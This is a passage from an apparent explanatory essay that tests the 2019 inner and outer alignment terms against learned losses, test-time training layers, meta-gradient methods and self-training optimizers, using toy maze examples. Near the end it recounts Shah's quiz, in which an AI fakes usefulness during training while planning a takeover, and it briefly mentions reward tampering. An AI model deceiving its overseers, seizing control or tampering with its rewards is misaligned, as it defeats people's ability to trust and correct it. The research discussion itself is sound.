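Both losses favor the red door in every training maze, so policies trained under either can score perfectly on $J$. The mazes include dead ends so that the losses aren't equivalent. If every route ended at the door or the lamp, and $p$ were the share that reached the door, loss A would be $-p$ and loss B would be $-0.8 - 0.2p$. Loss B's gradient would then be a fifth of loss A's, so training under loss B with five times the learning rate would produce the same policy.

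The test maze would offer a blue door and a red lamp. Policies trained under A should choose the door whether they pursue $J$ or their loss, so only the B policies' choice can help distinguish the two. If the B policies choose the lamp while the A policies choose the door, the loss has influenced what they pursue. If both groups choose the door, they have generalized in line with $J$. If both choose the lamp, they probably share a preference for red that does not depend on the loss.

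Each loss would need many training runs, because a network's random starting point can also affect what it learns to pursue. The policies would also have to match on $J$. Otherwise, a B policy might visit lamps only because it had not finished learning to prefer doors.

Intermediate weights would make the test sharper. With weights $(1-w, w)$, the loss gives the blue door a weight of $1-w$ and the lamp a weight of $w$. A policy that pursues its loss should switch from the door to the lamp when $w$ passes 0.5. If the policy merely formed a habit of going to lamps because the loss rewarded them early in training, it could switch at some other weight, or there might be no clear switch.

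A real study would also use losses found by an outer loop. It could perhaps run the loop several times with the same $J$ and keep losses that train equally good policies but differ in how they score behavior in other situations. If the policies' choices in those situations reflected the differences between their losses, an engineer could predict something about a policy in new situations by examining the loss that trained it. If they did not, even a loss with two readable weights would be a poor guide to what its policies pursue.

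## Do the terms still apply when the two loops are not separate?

Some of the terms still apply. The 2019 terms assume separate stages, with a base objective acting before deployment and a mesa-objective acting inside the finished model. But part of a language model can keep training while the model reads, so a learned loss can still be in use after deployment. In online meta-gradient methods, $\phi$ and the policy change together throughout a single run. A learned optimizer can also train other learned optimizers, or itself.

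### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is usually a piece of text, but it can also be a list of numbers. A trained transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads, yet its predictions often improve as it sees more of the sequence, much as RL² agents improve with experience. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) explain that some small transformers improve by using gradient descent to fit a model to what they have read so far.

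In their simplest task, each observation is a matrix times the previous observation, plus noise. Every sequence has its own random matrix, so a network can't memorize the answer and has to work out the matrix from the sequence itself. The hypothesis was that the network holds an estimate $\Phi$ of the matrix in its activations and improves it by lowering

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12 \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

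where $s_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives $\Phi = \eta \sum s_{t'+1} s_{t'}^\top$. The prediction for the next observation is then

$$\Phi s_t = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'} \cdot s_t)$$

This is a weighted sum of past observations, and each one counts for more if the observation just before it resembles the current one. A transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different positions, compute weighted sums of this kind, so one simplified attention layer can carry out the step exactly. For the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25 and $\eta = 0.8$, the estimate is $0.8 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5) = 0.5$. The prediction is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, which continues the pattern.

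Training produced this mechanism without anyone building it in. In a network made of one simplified attention layer, the trained weights matched the construction almost exactly, and the error was the same as for one well-tuned gradient step. This is direct evidence about the mechanism, but the evidence for deeper networks is weaker. As sequences grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a related algorithm, and linear readouts of the transformer's layers recovered quantities that the algorithm would compute. However, a different algorithm might produce the same results. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled tasks.

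The 2019 terms apply fairly well here. Gradient descent on the prediction error is the base optimizer, the transformer is the learned algorithm, and von Oswald and colleagues call $L_t$ the mesa-objective. The training task was prediction, so the test that excluded VeLO doesn't exclude these networks. It is less clear that the network represents $L_t$ explicitly, as the definition of an optimizer requires. In the construction, the layer computes a sum equal to a gradient descent step on $L_t$, but nothing computes the value of $L_t$ itself.

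### Layers that train as they read

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, put the inner training there on purpose. Their test-time training (TTT) layer stores what it has read in the weights $W$ of a small model $f$. In the basic version, it takes one gradient step on those weights for each token $x_t$:

$$L_\phi(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\phi_K x_t; W) - \phi_V x_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_W L_\phi(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

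The layer then outputs $f(\phi_Q x_t; W_t)$. The matrix $\phi_K$ picks out the part of the token that the small model receives, $\phi_V$ picks out the part it has to predict, and $\phi_Q$ forms the query that produces the output. The outer loop learns all three matrices. It is the ordinary training of the language model to reduce next-token prediction error, except that it differentiates through the inner steps.

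Suppose every quantity is a single number, with $f(x; W) = Wx$, $x_t = 1$, $\phi_K = 1$ and $\phi_V = 3$. The inner loss is then $(W-3)^2$, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves $W$ from 0 to 0.6. The outer loop set the target to 3, a number that appears nowhere in the text, because training the memory toward it improved the language model's predictions.

$L_\phi$ is a learned loss in the same sense as ML3's, because an outer loop found it and gradient descent on it trains a model's weights. It is therefore a base objective if we treat the inner loop as the base optimizer. But $L_\phi$ is also part of the deployed model. Deleting the maze system's learned loss after training would not have changed the agent's routes, whereas a language model without $\phi_K$ and $\phi_V$ could no longer update its memory. If we treat the outer loop as the base optimizer instead, the whole language model is the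 learned algorithm, and $L_\phi$, which the model optimizes internally, is close to a mesa-objective.

$L_\phi$ is close to a mesa-objective but not quite one, because it selects among settings of the memory $W$, whereas a mesa-objective selects among a system's outputs. The network never uses $L_\phi$ to compare possible next words. The term "policy" no longer refers to anything if it means the thing that the learned loss trains and people then use. The loss trains $W$, which starts afresh with each new text, while people use the whole network, including the loss. The meta-objective $J$ still refers to the next-token error.

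In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced the single step with a complete solution. At every token, their layer finds the $W$ with the lowest squared error over all the tokens so far, counting older tokens less and penalizing large weights. They relate this to the 2019 paper but note that training discovers only the objectives, since people wrote the optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization. A MesaNet also has many objectives, because every layer has several units called heads and each head has its own. The problems that different heads solved varied widely in difficulty, so speaking of "the" mesa-objective of a MesaNet would be misleading.

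Both designs work as language models. Sun and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which predicted text better than Mamba, a strong recurrent design, when given 8,000 tokens of context. Their models kept improving with up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving at about 16,000. However, the version with the larger inner model was slow to run. A MesaNet with a billion parameters roughly matched a transformer's average prediction error on texts of 2,048 tokens, but it recalled information from the text less accurately (41.8% compared with 52.3%).

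### Newer inner losses

Much of the later work changes what the memory learns to predict. *Anchor* (2026) describes a series of such refinements and gives the inner objective another name, the "attentional bias". Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the learned loss. Their model takes gradient steps on its ordinary next-token loss while it reads, and the outer loop trains the weights that these steps start from. With three billion parameters, it benefited from longer texts as much as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. Both loops use next-token error, so there is no learned loss to classify.

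In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) criticize earlier inner objectives as "misaligned with the model's own prediction objective". Their concern is accuracy rather than safety. The earlier targets were learned blends of the network's internal states around a token. They instead use the network's state at the next token, passed through one learned matrix. This raised the scores of four existing language models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on a test of retrieval from long texts. Under matched conditions, the blended targets scored at least five points lower than the next-token target.

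Their inner objective also changes between training and use, so the inner loss in the training code is not the one the deployed model uses. During training, the layer takes gradient steps on $-v \cdot Wk$, where $k$ is the memory's input and $v$ is the target. In use, it solves a squared-error problem with the same targets over the whole prompt, or over the last 8,192 tokens if the prompt is longer.

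| Design | What trains the memory during reading | What the outer loop learned about that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers of 2023 | Error in predicting the next observation | All of it, and the step as well |
| TTT layer | Error in predicting one part of a token from another | Which parts |
| MesaNet | The same kind of error, over the whole text so far | Which parts, and how fast old tokens fade |
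| End-to-end TTT | Next-token error | Nothing |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Match with the network's state at the next token | One matrix applied to the target |

### Does the inner loss act as a goal?

If a TTT layer pursued its inner loss as a goal, one might expect the model to do better when the layer lowers that loss further, and to do badly when the layer raises it. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. When they gave trained models extra inner steps for each update, the inner loss fell but the models' outputs got steadily worse. They also trained new models whose layers used gradient ascent on the inner loss instead of gradient descent.

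| Model | Measure | Descending the inner loss | Climbing the inner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| Image classifier | Accuracy | 79.34% | 79.61% |
| Generator of new camera views | Image quality (higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 |

The outer loop can compensate for a reversed inner step, which makes the result less surprising. If the inner loss is $-v \cdot Wk$, a descent step adds $\eta v k^\top$ to the memory and an ascent step subtracts it. Since $v = \phi_V x$, the outer loop can restore the original layer by reversing the sign of $\phi_V$. We can therefore infer little from whether the inner loop minimizes or maximizes its loss unless we also know how the rest of the network uses the memory. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers mix information as a simplified attention layer does and do not really memorize. They retrained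 each reversed model from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show that an already trained model would still work if its inner step were reversed.

The harm from extra steps resembles what happened when the one-parameter loss, which was tuned for three steps, was used to train a policy for longer. MesaNets do worse with fewer steps. They were trained with 30 solver steps per token, and cutting that number uniformly made their predictions worse, especially late in a text. Both results suggest that these networks depend on roughly the amount of inner optimization they had in training. However, Liu and colleagues' reversal could not work on a MesaNet, because the squared error it minimizes has no maximum.

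Hubinger and colleagues used the word "mesa-objective" to discuss systems that might skilfully pursue the wrong thing. An inner prediction loss carries little of that risk by itself. It scores a memory's settings by how well they fit text the model has already read, and it doesn't score actions or states of the world. The layer also lowers the loss by a fixed procedure, so it can't search for other ways to do so.

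An inner objective that suited training can still carry over to a new task that it fits badly. In a 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues gave their transformers sequences that alternated between inputs and labels. The networks had learned to treat each pair of neighboring elements as an example, so they also tried to predict each new input from the unrelated label before it. Their errors rose at first and then fell, and a specially trained separator token helped considerably. The mismatch made the predictions less accurate but did no other harm.

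Some newer systems train on text that may be wrong. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a language model that takes gradient steps on reasoning traces before it writes its final solution. The inner loss measures how well the model predicts the traces, and the outer loss scores the adapted model on the task. A mistaken trace can be as easy to predict as a correct one, so the outer loop has to produce a model that still answers well after training on both.

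A model can also train on its own writing. When Tandon and colleagues' model writes a long answer, it takes a gradient step each time the new text fills a batch. It could lower its inner loss by writing repetitive text, which is easy to predict, much as the learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments made their own targets more predictable. Neither loop encourages this, because the inner gradient treats the words as fixed and the outer loop trains on existing text that the model can't influence. If developers later applied reinforcement learning to the model's long answers, the outer loop could begin to favor text for its effect on the model's own weights. Any resulting goal would be a policy objective $G$ of the whole network, separate from the inner loss.

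### When the loss and the policy change together

Online meta-gradient methods alternate between inner-loop and outer-loop updates. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) used this approach to adjust the return that an agent learns to maximize. Their $\phi$ contains the discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and a setting that controls how much the agent relies on its own value estimates. After each policy update, they test the new policy on fresh experience, using a fixed reference version of the return as $J$, and adjust $\phi$ by an approximate meta-gradient. The method set a record on 57 Atari games.

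Changing $\gamma$ can reverse which of two rewards training favors. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 after two steps or a reward of 2 after ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are worth 0.81 and 0.70, so the near reward is better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they are worth 0.98 and 1.81. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 during a run, early updates push the policy toward the near reward and later ones toward the far one.

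The parameters at the end of such a run are

$$\theta_N = \theta_0 - \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_\theta L_{\phi_k}(\theta_k)$$

Each $\phi_k$ was used for one update, and the final $\phi_N$ was used for none. The one-parameter problem shows how misleading the final loss can be. Let $J = (\theta-1)^2$, $L_\phi = (\theta-\phi)^2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ as before, but now let $\phi$ take a step of size 1 down the one-step meta-gradient after every policy update.

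| Step | $\theta$ | $\phi$, the minimum of the current loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

If the run stops after nine steps, the final loss has its minimum at 1.28, and the policy is at 1.35. Nine steps on that loss from the same starting point would have reached only 1.11, and no number of steps would have passed 1.28. The policy therefore did not train on any finished loss. $\theta$ and $\phi$ also do not descend a single shared loss together. A higher $\phi$ pushes the next change in $\theta$ up, while a higher $\theta$ pushes the next change in $\phi$ down, so the pair fails the symmetry test. Separate learning rates can't fix this, because they change only the sizes of the two effects, not their opposite signs. With more steps, both $\theta$ and $\phi$ spiral in toward 1.

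Xu and colleagues recognized a practical form of the problem in 2018. They warned that a policy "may have specialised to old returns", so they gave it the current $\phi$ as an extra input to help it learn suitable behavior for different settings. Because this policy, unlike most, receives a description of its loss, a simple test could show whether it pursues the objective described. A tester could keep the environment the same, vary only the $\gamma$ that the policy receives, and offer the near and far rewards from the example. A policy that used the description correctly would switch from the near reward to the far one when $\gamma$ rose past about 0.917.

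In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave the outer loop much more to learn. In their method, FRODO, a neural network takes a stretch of experience as input and computes a target for the agent's predictions. They chose to learn a target because they expected it to give more stable updates than a freely learned loss. Stability matters more in a single run because there is no later lifetime in which to correct a divergence.

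In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling pellet. FRODO's inner update used only three moves at a time, too few to play perfectly by looking ahead. The network learned to use the agent's predictions about later moves, as temporal-difference (TD) learning does, and the agents learned to play perfectly. In a second task, one of the rewards changed every 960 steps. FRODO's predictions were more accurate than those of TD with any of the settings tried, and they recovered better from the changes. On the 57 Atari games, FRODO's median score eventually passed that of a strong hand-written method.

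In these systems, "base objective" no longer refers to a single thing. One can still speak of the base objective at step 500, but no single base objective trained the policy. With DiscoRL, people can inspect the frozen rule that trained a new agent, whereas here the rule used early in the run no longer exists unless someone saved it. $J$ is still a single objective with a fixed formula, but its values can shift during training in some versions of FRODO because it includes the agent's own estimates of future reward. In Catch, it used only rewards that the agent received.

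How much this matters depends on how much of the loss the outer loop can change. In *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) use meta-gradients to choose extra quantities for a trading agent to predict, and they report better trading performance than existing methods on four stock indexes. The agent also trains on its trading reward throughout, so the largest part of its base objective stays fixed while the prediction tasks change.

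### Optimizers that train themselves

An outer loop also needs an optimizer to adjust $\phi$, usually a hand-written one such as Adam. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) tried using their fully trained learned optimizer, which had drifted toward small weights, to do this. They reported evidence that it could train a new learned optimizer from random weights, a task unlike those in its own meta-training.

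This involves two sets of weights, although people describe it as an optimizer training itself. The finished optimizer changes the new one and stays as it was, so "outer loop", "inner loop" and $J$ still refer to the same things. Only "the learned optimizer" becomes ambiguous, because optimizers of the same design are now at both levels. Later, Metz and colleagues also removed the hand-written optimizer from the start of the process. They had a population of randomly initialized optimizers train themselves, while a form of population-based training favored the better ones. Progress was slow at first but sped up as the optimizers improved.

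An example with a single parameter shows what can go wrong when an optimizer trains its own weights. Let $\phi$ be a learning rate, and let $J$ be the value of $(\theta-1)^2$ after one step of gradient descent from $\theta = 0$. The step reaches $\theta = 2\phi$, so $J = (2\phi-1)^2$, and the best learning rate is 0.5. The slope of $J$ with respect to $\phi$ is $4(2\phi-1)$. To update $\phi$, an ordinary outer loop multiplies this slope by a fixed rate, here 0.1, while a self-training optimizer multiplies it by $\phi$ itself.

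| Outer updates | $\phi$ with a fixed outer rate of 0.1 | $\phi$ as its own outer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.35 |

The first update is the same in both columns. After that, the self-training optimizer's rate is too large for adjusting $\phi$, and the third update makes the rate negative, so the optimizer then performs gradient ascent on any loss it receives. Starting closer to 0.5 would only delay this, because each update roughly triples a small error. $J$ measures how well $\phi$ trains $\theta$, but self-training also requires $\phi$ to be good at training $\phi$. A population helps because selection can discard members whose self-training fails in this way.

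"Base optimizer" and "learned algorithm" now refer to the same object, so we can't tell a base objective from a mesa-objective by asking which of the two uses it. It is still clear what $J$ refers to, because people wrote it and the optimizer can't change it.

Kirsch has worked on removing the boundary between the levels in two stages. The first is a method called VSML, in which a recurrent network learns new tasks entirely in its activations, without explicit gradients or weight updates. The network can even implement backpropagation this way, but a separate outer loop still has to train it. The second stage, work with Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2022, aims at self-referential systems that improve themselves without any "hard-wired meta-optimization". Such a network changes its own weights, including those that determine its later changes.

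Fitness monotonic execution gives more computing time to versions of a network that have performed better. With nothing else to guide the changes, networks learned to solve bandit problems and simple control tasks. These problems are small, so the experiments demonstrate the principle but give little evidence of how far it would scale.

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are no longer distinct, and the inner and outer loops are no longer separate training processes. Something like a base optimizer remains, because the rule that allocates computing time selects among learned algorithms by their scores. Those scores are the only objective that people still specify.

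## When a learned loss goes wrong, is that an outer or an inner alignment failure?

It can be either, depending on which loop one calls the base optimizer. If it is the inner loop, a faulty learned loss is a faulty base objective, so the failure is outer. If it is the outer loop, the loss is the inner learner's mesa-objective, and the same failure is inner. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to repair or replace the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", mostly because they also caused confusion about ordinary training. The proposals that work best for a learned loss describe the feedback that each level of training received.

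### Three gaps

With one training loop, the 2019 terms cover two gaps, one between the designers' intention and the base objective and one between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A learned loss adds another object to the chain, and therefore another gap:

$$\text{intention} \;\to\; J \;\to\; L_\phi \;\to\; G$$

The maze system with the red doors can show the middle gap in isolation. The programmers wanted an agent that finds doors, but the outer loop learned weights of 0.2 for "door" and 0.8 for "red". Suppose an engineer uses this frozen loss to train a new policy in a building with blue doors and red lamps. With its sign reversed, the loss gives 0.8 to a route that ends at a lamp and 0.2 to one that ends at a door, so the policy learns to walk to the lamps. $J$ expresses what the programmers want, and the policy does what scores best under its loss, so the only failure is in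 the step from $J$ to the loss.

The original agent, which walked to the bare end of a corridor, is a different case because it never had a choice between a door and a lamp in its training mazes.

| Gap | Example | Inner loop as base optimizer | Outer loop as base optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and $J$ | $J$ counts cupboard doors, but the programmers want exits | Outer | Outer |
| $J$ and $L_\phi$ | The loss values a red lamp above a blue door | Outer | Inner |
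| $L_\phi$ and $G$ | The agent heads for the ends of corridors | Inner | No name |

The last gap has no name in the right-hand column because the 2019 terms stop one level below the base optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a base optimizer able to detect misaligned models might itself have to come from a third optimizer, which could bring back the same problem one layer up, but they don't name the extra gap. An older term, the "reward-result gap", covers only the last row. Leike and colleagues (2018) used it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for the difference between a learned reward model and the objective that a policy's behavior reveals.

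A gap can also help, as it did for the foraging bird, so it makes sense to call a learned loss faulty only when the policies trained on it do badly on $J$.

*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020) also moves the labels up a level, but in ordinary training. It treats the human designer as the base optimizer and gradient descent as the mesa-optimizer, whose "true objective" is to bring the gradients to zero. A run that settles in a shallow minimum is then as good at the true objective as one that settles in a deep minimum, but it is less well aligned with the designer's loss. On this labeling, even a run of gradient descent that gets stuck has an inner alignment problem. The author later said that the formula for the true objective was wrong.

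### Where each label points for a repair

An engineer who calls the lamp failure an outer alignment failure will probably look for a better loss. Changing the weights to (1, 0) takes seconds and fixes the next policy. But if the outer loop runs again on the red-door mazes, it may return (0.2, 0.8) or another pair that works equally well there.

An engineer who calls the failure inner will look at how the outer loop selected the loss. The usual remedy for a pseudo-aligned model is more varied training, but only some kinds of variety would help here. Adding red lamps to the meta-training mazes would not help if every door were still red, because the faulty loss gives a red door 1 and a red lamp 0.8, so policies trained on it would still choose the door. Some mazes must have both blue doors and red lamps. A policy trained with (0.2, 0.8) then goes to the lamp and scores 0 on $J$, so the outer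 loop has to find weights with $\phi_1 > \phi_2$. This repair takes longer, but it can also work on a loss network with thousands of weights that nobody knows how to edit.

The choice of label also affects which test seems appropriate. If the learned loss is the base objective, an inner alignment test checks whether the policy pursues that loss. The lamp-seeking policy passes this test, and only a test on $J$ reveals the problem.

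*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends first deciding how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. Its example is an AI that might kidnap people. If the AI is narrow, we expect the training process to prevent this, so the reward doesn't have to mention kidnapping. A learned loss needs a finer division of responsibility. If the outer loop was supposed to produce a loss that works in any building, its mazes were inadequate. If it only had to produce a loss for buildings with red doors, the engineer who used the loss elsewhere made the mistake.

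The boundary between the first two gaps also depends on whether the data counts as part of the objective. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in 2020 that an objective isn't well defined without its data. Swapping "true" and "false" in a classifier's objective has the same effect as swapping them in its dataset, so he classes bad training data as an outer problem too. In the maze system, $J$ was the share of mazes solved, and all of those mazes had red doors. On Wentworth's view, $J$ didn't fully express what the programmers wanted, because it didn't distinguish doors from red things. The lamp failure would then be an outer failure whichever loop is the base optimizer. Hubinger prefers to treat failures caused by a change of environment separately.

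### Contraception as a test case

The comparison with evolution in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) has the same ambiguity. The paper treats evolution as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers, and gives a decision not to have children as a possible example of their objectives differing. On this account, that decision is an inner alignment failure.

Singh and colleagues' account adds a level in between, the innate rewards from which people learn their motives. Fitness then corresponds to $J$, innate reward resembles a learned loss, and a person's motives are the policy objective $G$. The first gap disappears because evolution has no designer with intentions. We can speak of an outer failure only if we let fitness stand in for the intention.

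Whether contraception shows a gap between a couple's motives and their innate reward depends on why they use it. If they want sex without pregnancy, their motives match their innate reward, which still favors sex. But that reward no longer leads to children, much as the weight on "red" no longer leads to doors once the doors are blue. If another couple expects that raising a child would come to feel deeply rewarding, but decides against it because of plans they already have, their motives depart from the reward.

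| Reason for contraception | Gap | Evolution and brain only (2019) | Lifetime learning as base optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have sex without pregnancy | Fitness and innate reward | Inner | Outer |
| To keep existing plans, although a child would be rewarding | Innate reward and motives | Inner | Inner |

Under the 2019 description, both couples fall into one category. The description that includes lifetime learning separates them, but the first failure then counts as outer, even though evolution, not a person, produced the faulty reward. If evolution remains the base optimizer and innate reward counts as the mesa-objective, the first failure is inner and the second has no name.

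In a related argument, AI safety researcher Quintin Pope says that evolution affected people's goals only by optimizing their learning processes and reward circuitry. Once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, he argues, we learn nothing more about that person's goals from knowing about evolution. The same is true of a new policy trained under a frozen learned loss, since $J$ can affect the policy only through the loss. Pope concludes that the step from reward to values is better evidence about AI training than the step from evolution to values. A system with a learned loss has both steps, so both are relevant to it.

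### Steered optimizers

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, applies the terms inner and outer to a different design. In a steered optimizer, programmers write the inner layer, an algorithm that learns, models the world and plans. It may run for a single long episode without a reset. A second layer monitors and steers it, in the simplest case by calculating rewards. The inner layer searches for whatever predicts the rewards and adopts that as a goal. Programmers might build a system this way because they can't write the goal directly into its code. For example, an AI that learns its concepts from scratch starts with no concept of a paperclip, so they can't give it the goal of making paperclips at the outset.

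Outer alignment then means that the reward formula matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the inner layer's goals match the formula. Byrnes believes the human brain works roughly like this, with the subcortex steering the neocortex. The brain also fits the 2019 scheme, because evolution was the search process that produced the whole arrangement. Byrnes points out that the two schemes are compatible.

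His example of inner failure in a person is refusing to try a drug for fear of addiction. The person foresees that the drug would install a new goal and avoids it because of present goals. The couple who expect parenthood to be rewarding but decline it are in much the same position. This kind of failure is possible because steering continues while the agent acts, so the agent can learn how the steering works and plan around it. A policy trained with a method like ML3 cannot do this, because it never receives the loss and its training ends before deployment.

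Under these definitions, a faulty learned loss is clearly an outer alignment failure, because the reward formula is the point of comparison no matter who or what produced it. But the definitions merge the first two gaps, so an engineer who hears only that a system failed on outer alignment can't tell whether people wrote the wrong $J$ or the outer loop found a bad loss for a good $J$.

Byrnes also warns that improving inner alignment can make matters worse. A person who valued reward signals for their own sake would be something like a hedonist, and a similar AI would have a motive to tamper with its rewards. Good inner alignment also doesn't help when the loss itself is faulty. In the building with red lamps, a policy that hadn't learned its loss's bias toward red might have found more doors.

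### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the way that evolution built the brain. In the analogy he rejects, an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm can then think and learn without the search. He expects AGI to involve at most two of these three features. He instead compares the genome to source code, learning within a lifetime to training, an adult to the trained model, and evolution to the engineers.

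Part of the argument is that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people should be able to write them. Evolution can take decades to evaluate a single genome, and Byrnes asks readers to imagine machine learning with one gradient step per decade.

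A learned loss brings back the middle gap, which is absent when people write both the learner and its reward. Byrnes put the meta-learning he had seen in the same category as tuning settings by trial and error, because people had designed the learning algorithm and the outer loop only adjusted it. He added that any exceptions had not produced leading results. Later evidence is more mixed. The loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* took 1.28 million training runs on simulated robots, which supports his point about the computation required. But DiscoRL's machine-discovered rule later beat every earlier hand-designed rule on Atari, although people still chose the general form of its updates.

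One reader objected that Byrnes had not dealt with the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human insight. If the lesson extends to learning algorithms, outer loops will eventually do more of the design work. Another defense of the evolution analogy claims only that evolution is an example of selection for one thing producing creatures that want something else, not proof that AI systems will be misaligned. The example would hold even if evolution had shaped only the settings of a learning process.

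The dispute is mainly about how people will build AGI. Even if Byrnes is right about that, the comparison with evolution can fit a system whose loss was learned by an outer loop. In such a system, the outer loop corresponds to evolution, the learned loss to innate reward, and the trained model's objective to motives. Ordinary training on a hand-written loss has only the last two levels, because no outer loop produced the loss.

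### The revised definitions of 2020

Hubinger revised the 2019 definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it with perfect training and unlimited data is trying to do something humans would not judge to be bad. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective it was trained under.

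That last phrase settles part of the ambiguity. The lamp-seeking policy was trained on the learned loss, so the learned loss is its base objective. The best policy for that loss goes to lamps, so this is an outer alignment failure. However, if the system is the whole inner learner, it was trained on $J$, and the failure is inner again. A writer therefore has to say which system the definitions apply to. This is easy for a policy trained with ML3, but harder for a language model with test-time training layers, because the model contains its learned loss and keeps using it after deployment.

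The definition of outer alignment also works poorly for losses that suit short training runs. A reviewer of the post found its definitions confusing and suggested making them precise in a very simple model. The one-parameter problem from earlier can serve as that model. Suppose the designers want $\theta = 1$, so that $J = (\theta-1)^2$ expresses their intention, and training lasts three steps, starting from $\theta = 0$.

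| Loss used for training | Its own optimum | Outer aligned (2020)? | $\theta$ after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 1 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Learned loss | 2.05 | No | 1.00 |

Three steps of training on the loss that fails the test produce exactly the model the designers want, while three steps on the loss that passes get only halfway there. The definition is about the result of unlimited training, but the outer loop selected the learned loss for its result after three steps. The test still gives a useful warning, since training on the same loss for longer would do harm.

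A more basic objection to comparing these objectives is that a base objective ranks whole systems while a mesa-objective ranks a system's outputs, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to agree. In the maze system, one can get around this because the learned loss is an average of scores for individual routes, and a planner can use the same scores. The loss network in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, however, takes in hundreds of steps of experience together with the policy's action probabilities, so its value need not contain a separate score for each action to compare with $G$.

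### Sorting failures by their feedback

In early 2023, Rohin Shah described a quiz given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to software and earns a reward when human programmers accept them. During training, the programmers always judge the changes correctly. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI was already planning a takeover during training and wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds information to the first, so the first can't be a clear case of outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner.

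One of several ways Shah considered to make the categories precise is to compare the objective the designers used with the one the system's behavior reveals. This requires knowing what reward the system would have received in situations that never came up in training, and there may be no clear answer when human programmers are the judges. A learned loss makes this easier, since anyone can run it on a new route and read off 0.8 for a lamp. But one reader pointed out that a value never used in training has no influence on the final model, so it makes little sense to classify the model's failures by it. For example, the agent that walked to the end of the corridor had a loss that overvalued lamps, but that had nothing to do with its behavior.

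Another approach classifies failures using only the feedback that training actually gave. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalized badly from it. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* similarly classifies failures by cause, separating those due mainly to incorrect training rewards from those due mainly to inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a model generalizes.

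Applied to each level separately, this approach gives a clear description of the faulty loss:

| What was learned | Feedback during its training | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The loss with weights (0.2, 0.8) | Correct: $J$ rewarded only policies that reached doors | It generalized badly to blue doors and red lamps |
| The new policy in the building with lamps | Incorrect: the loss favored lamps over doors | It learned what the feedback favored |
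| The original policy in the red-door mazes | Correct: every rewarded route ended at a door | It generalized badly and headed for corridor ends |

The lamp failure is therefore an inner alignment failure for the loss and an outer alignment failure for the policy, and these don't conflict. The table also separates the lamp-seeking policy from the original one, although the same two weights trained both.

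Shah nonetheless advises against sorting failures into outer and inner, because most real failures will be a mixture of both. It's unclear, for example, how much bad feedback would make a failure outer. Learned losses that change during a run, like those in AdaLFL, could easily give good feedback at one stage and bad feedback at another. Shah would use the distinction at most to structure a plan, with one step that produces good feedback and another that searches for new situations in which the system behaves badly. To describe failures, Shah prefers more direct terms such as feedback quality and data distribution. These terms are enough to describe the lamp failure, as long as we say which level the feedback was for.

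### What is GPT-3's base objective?

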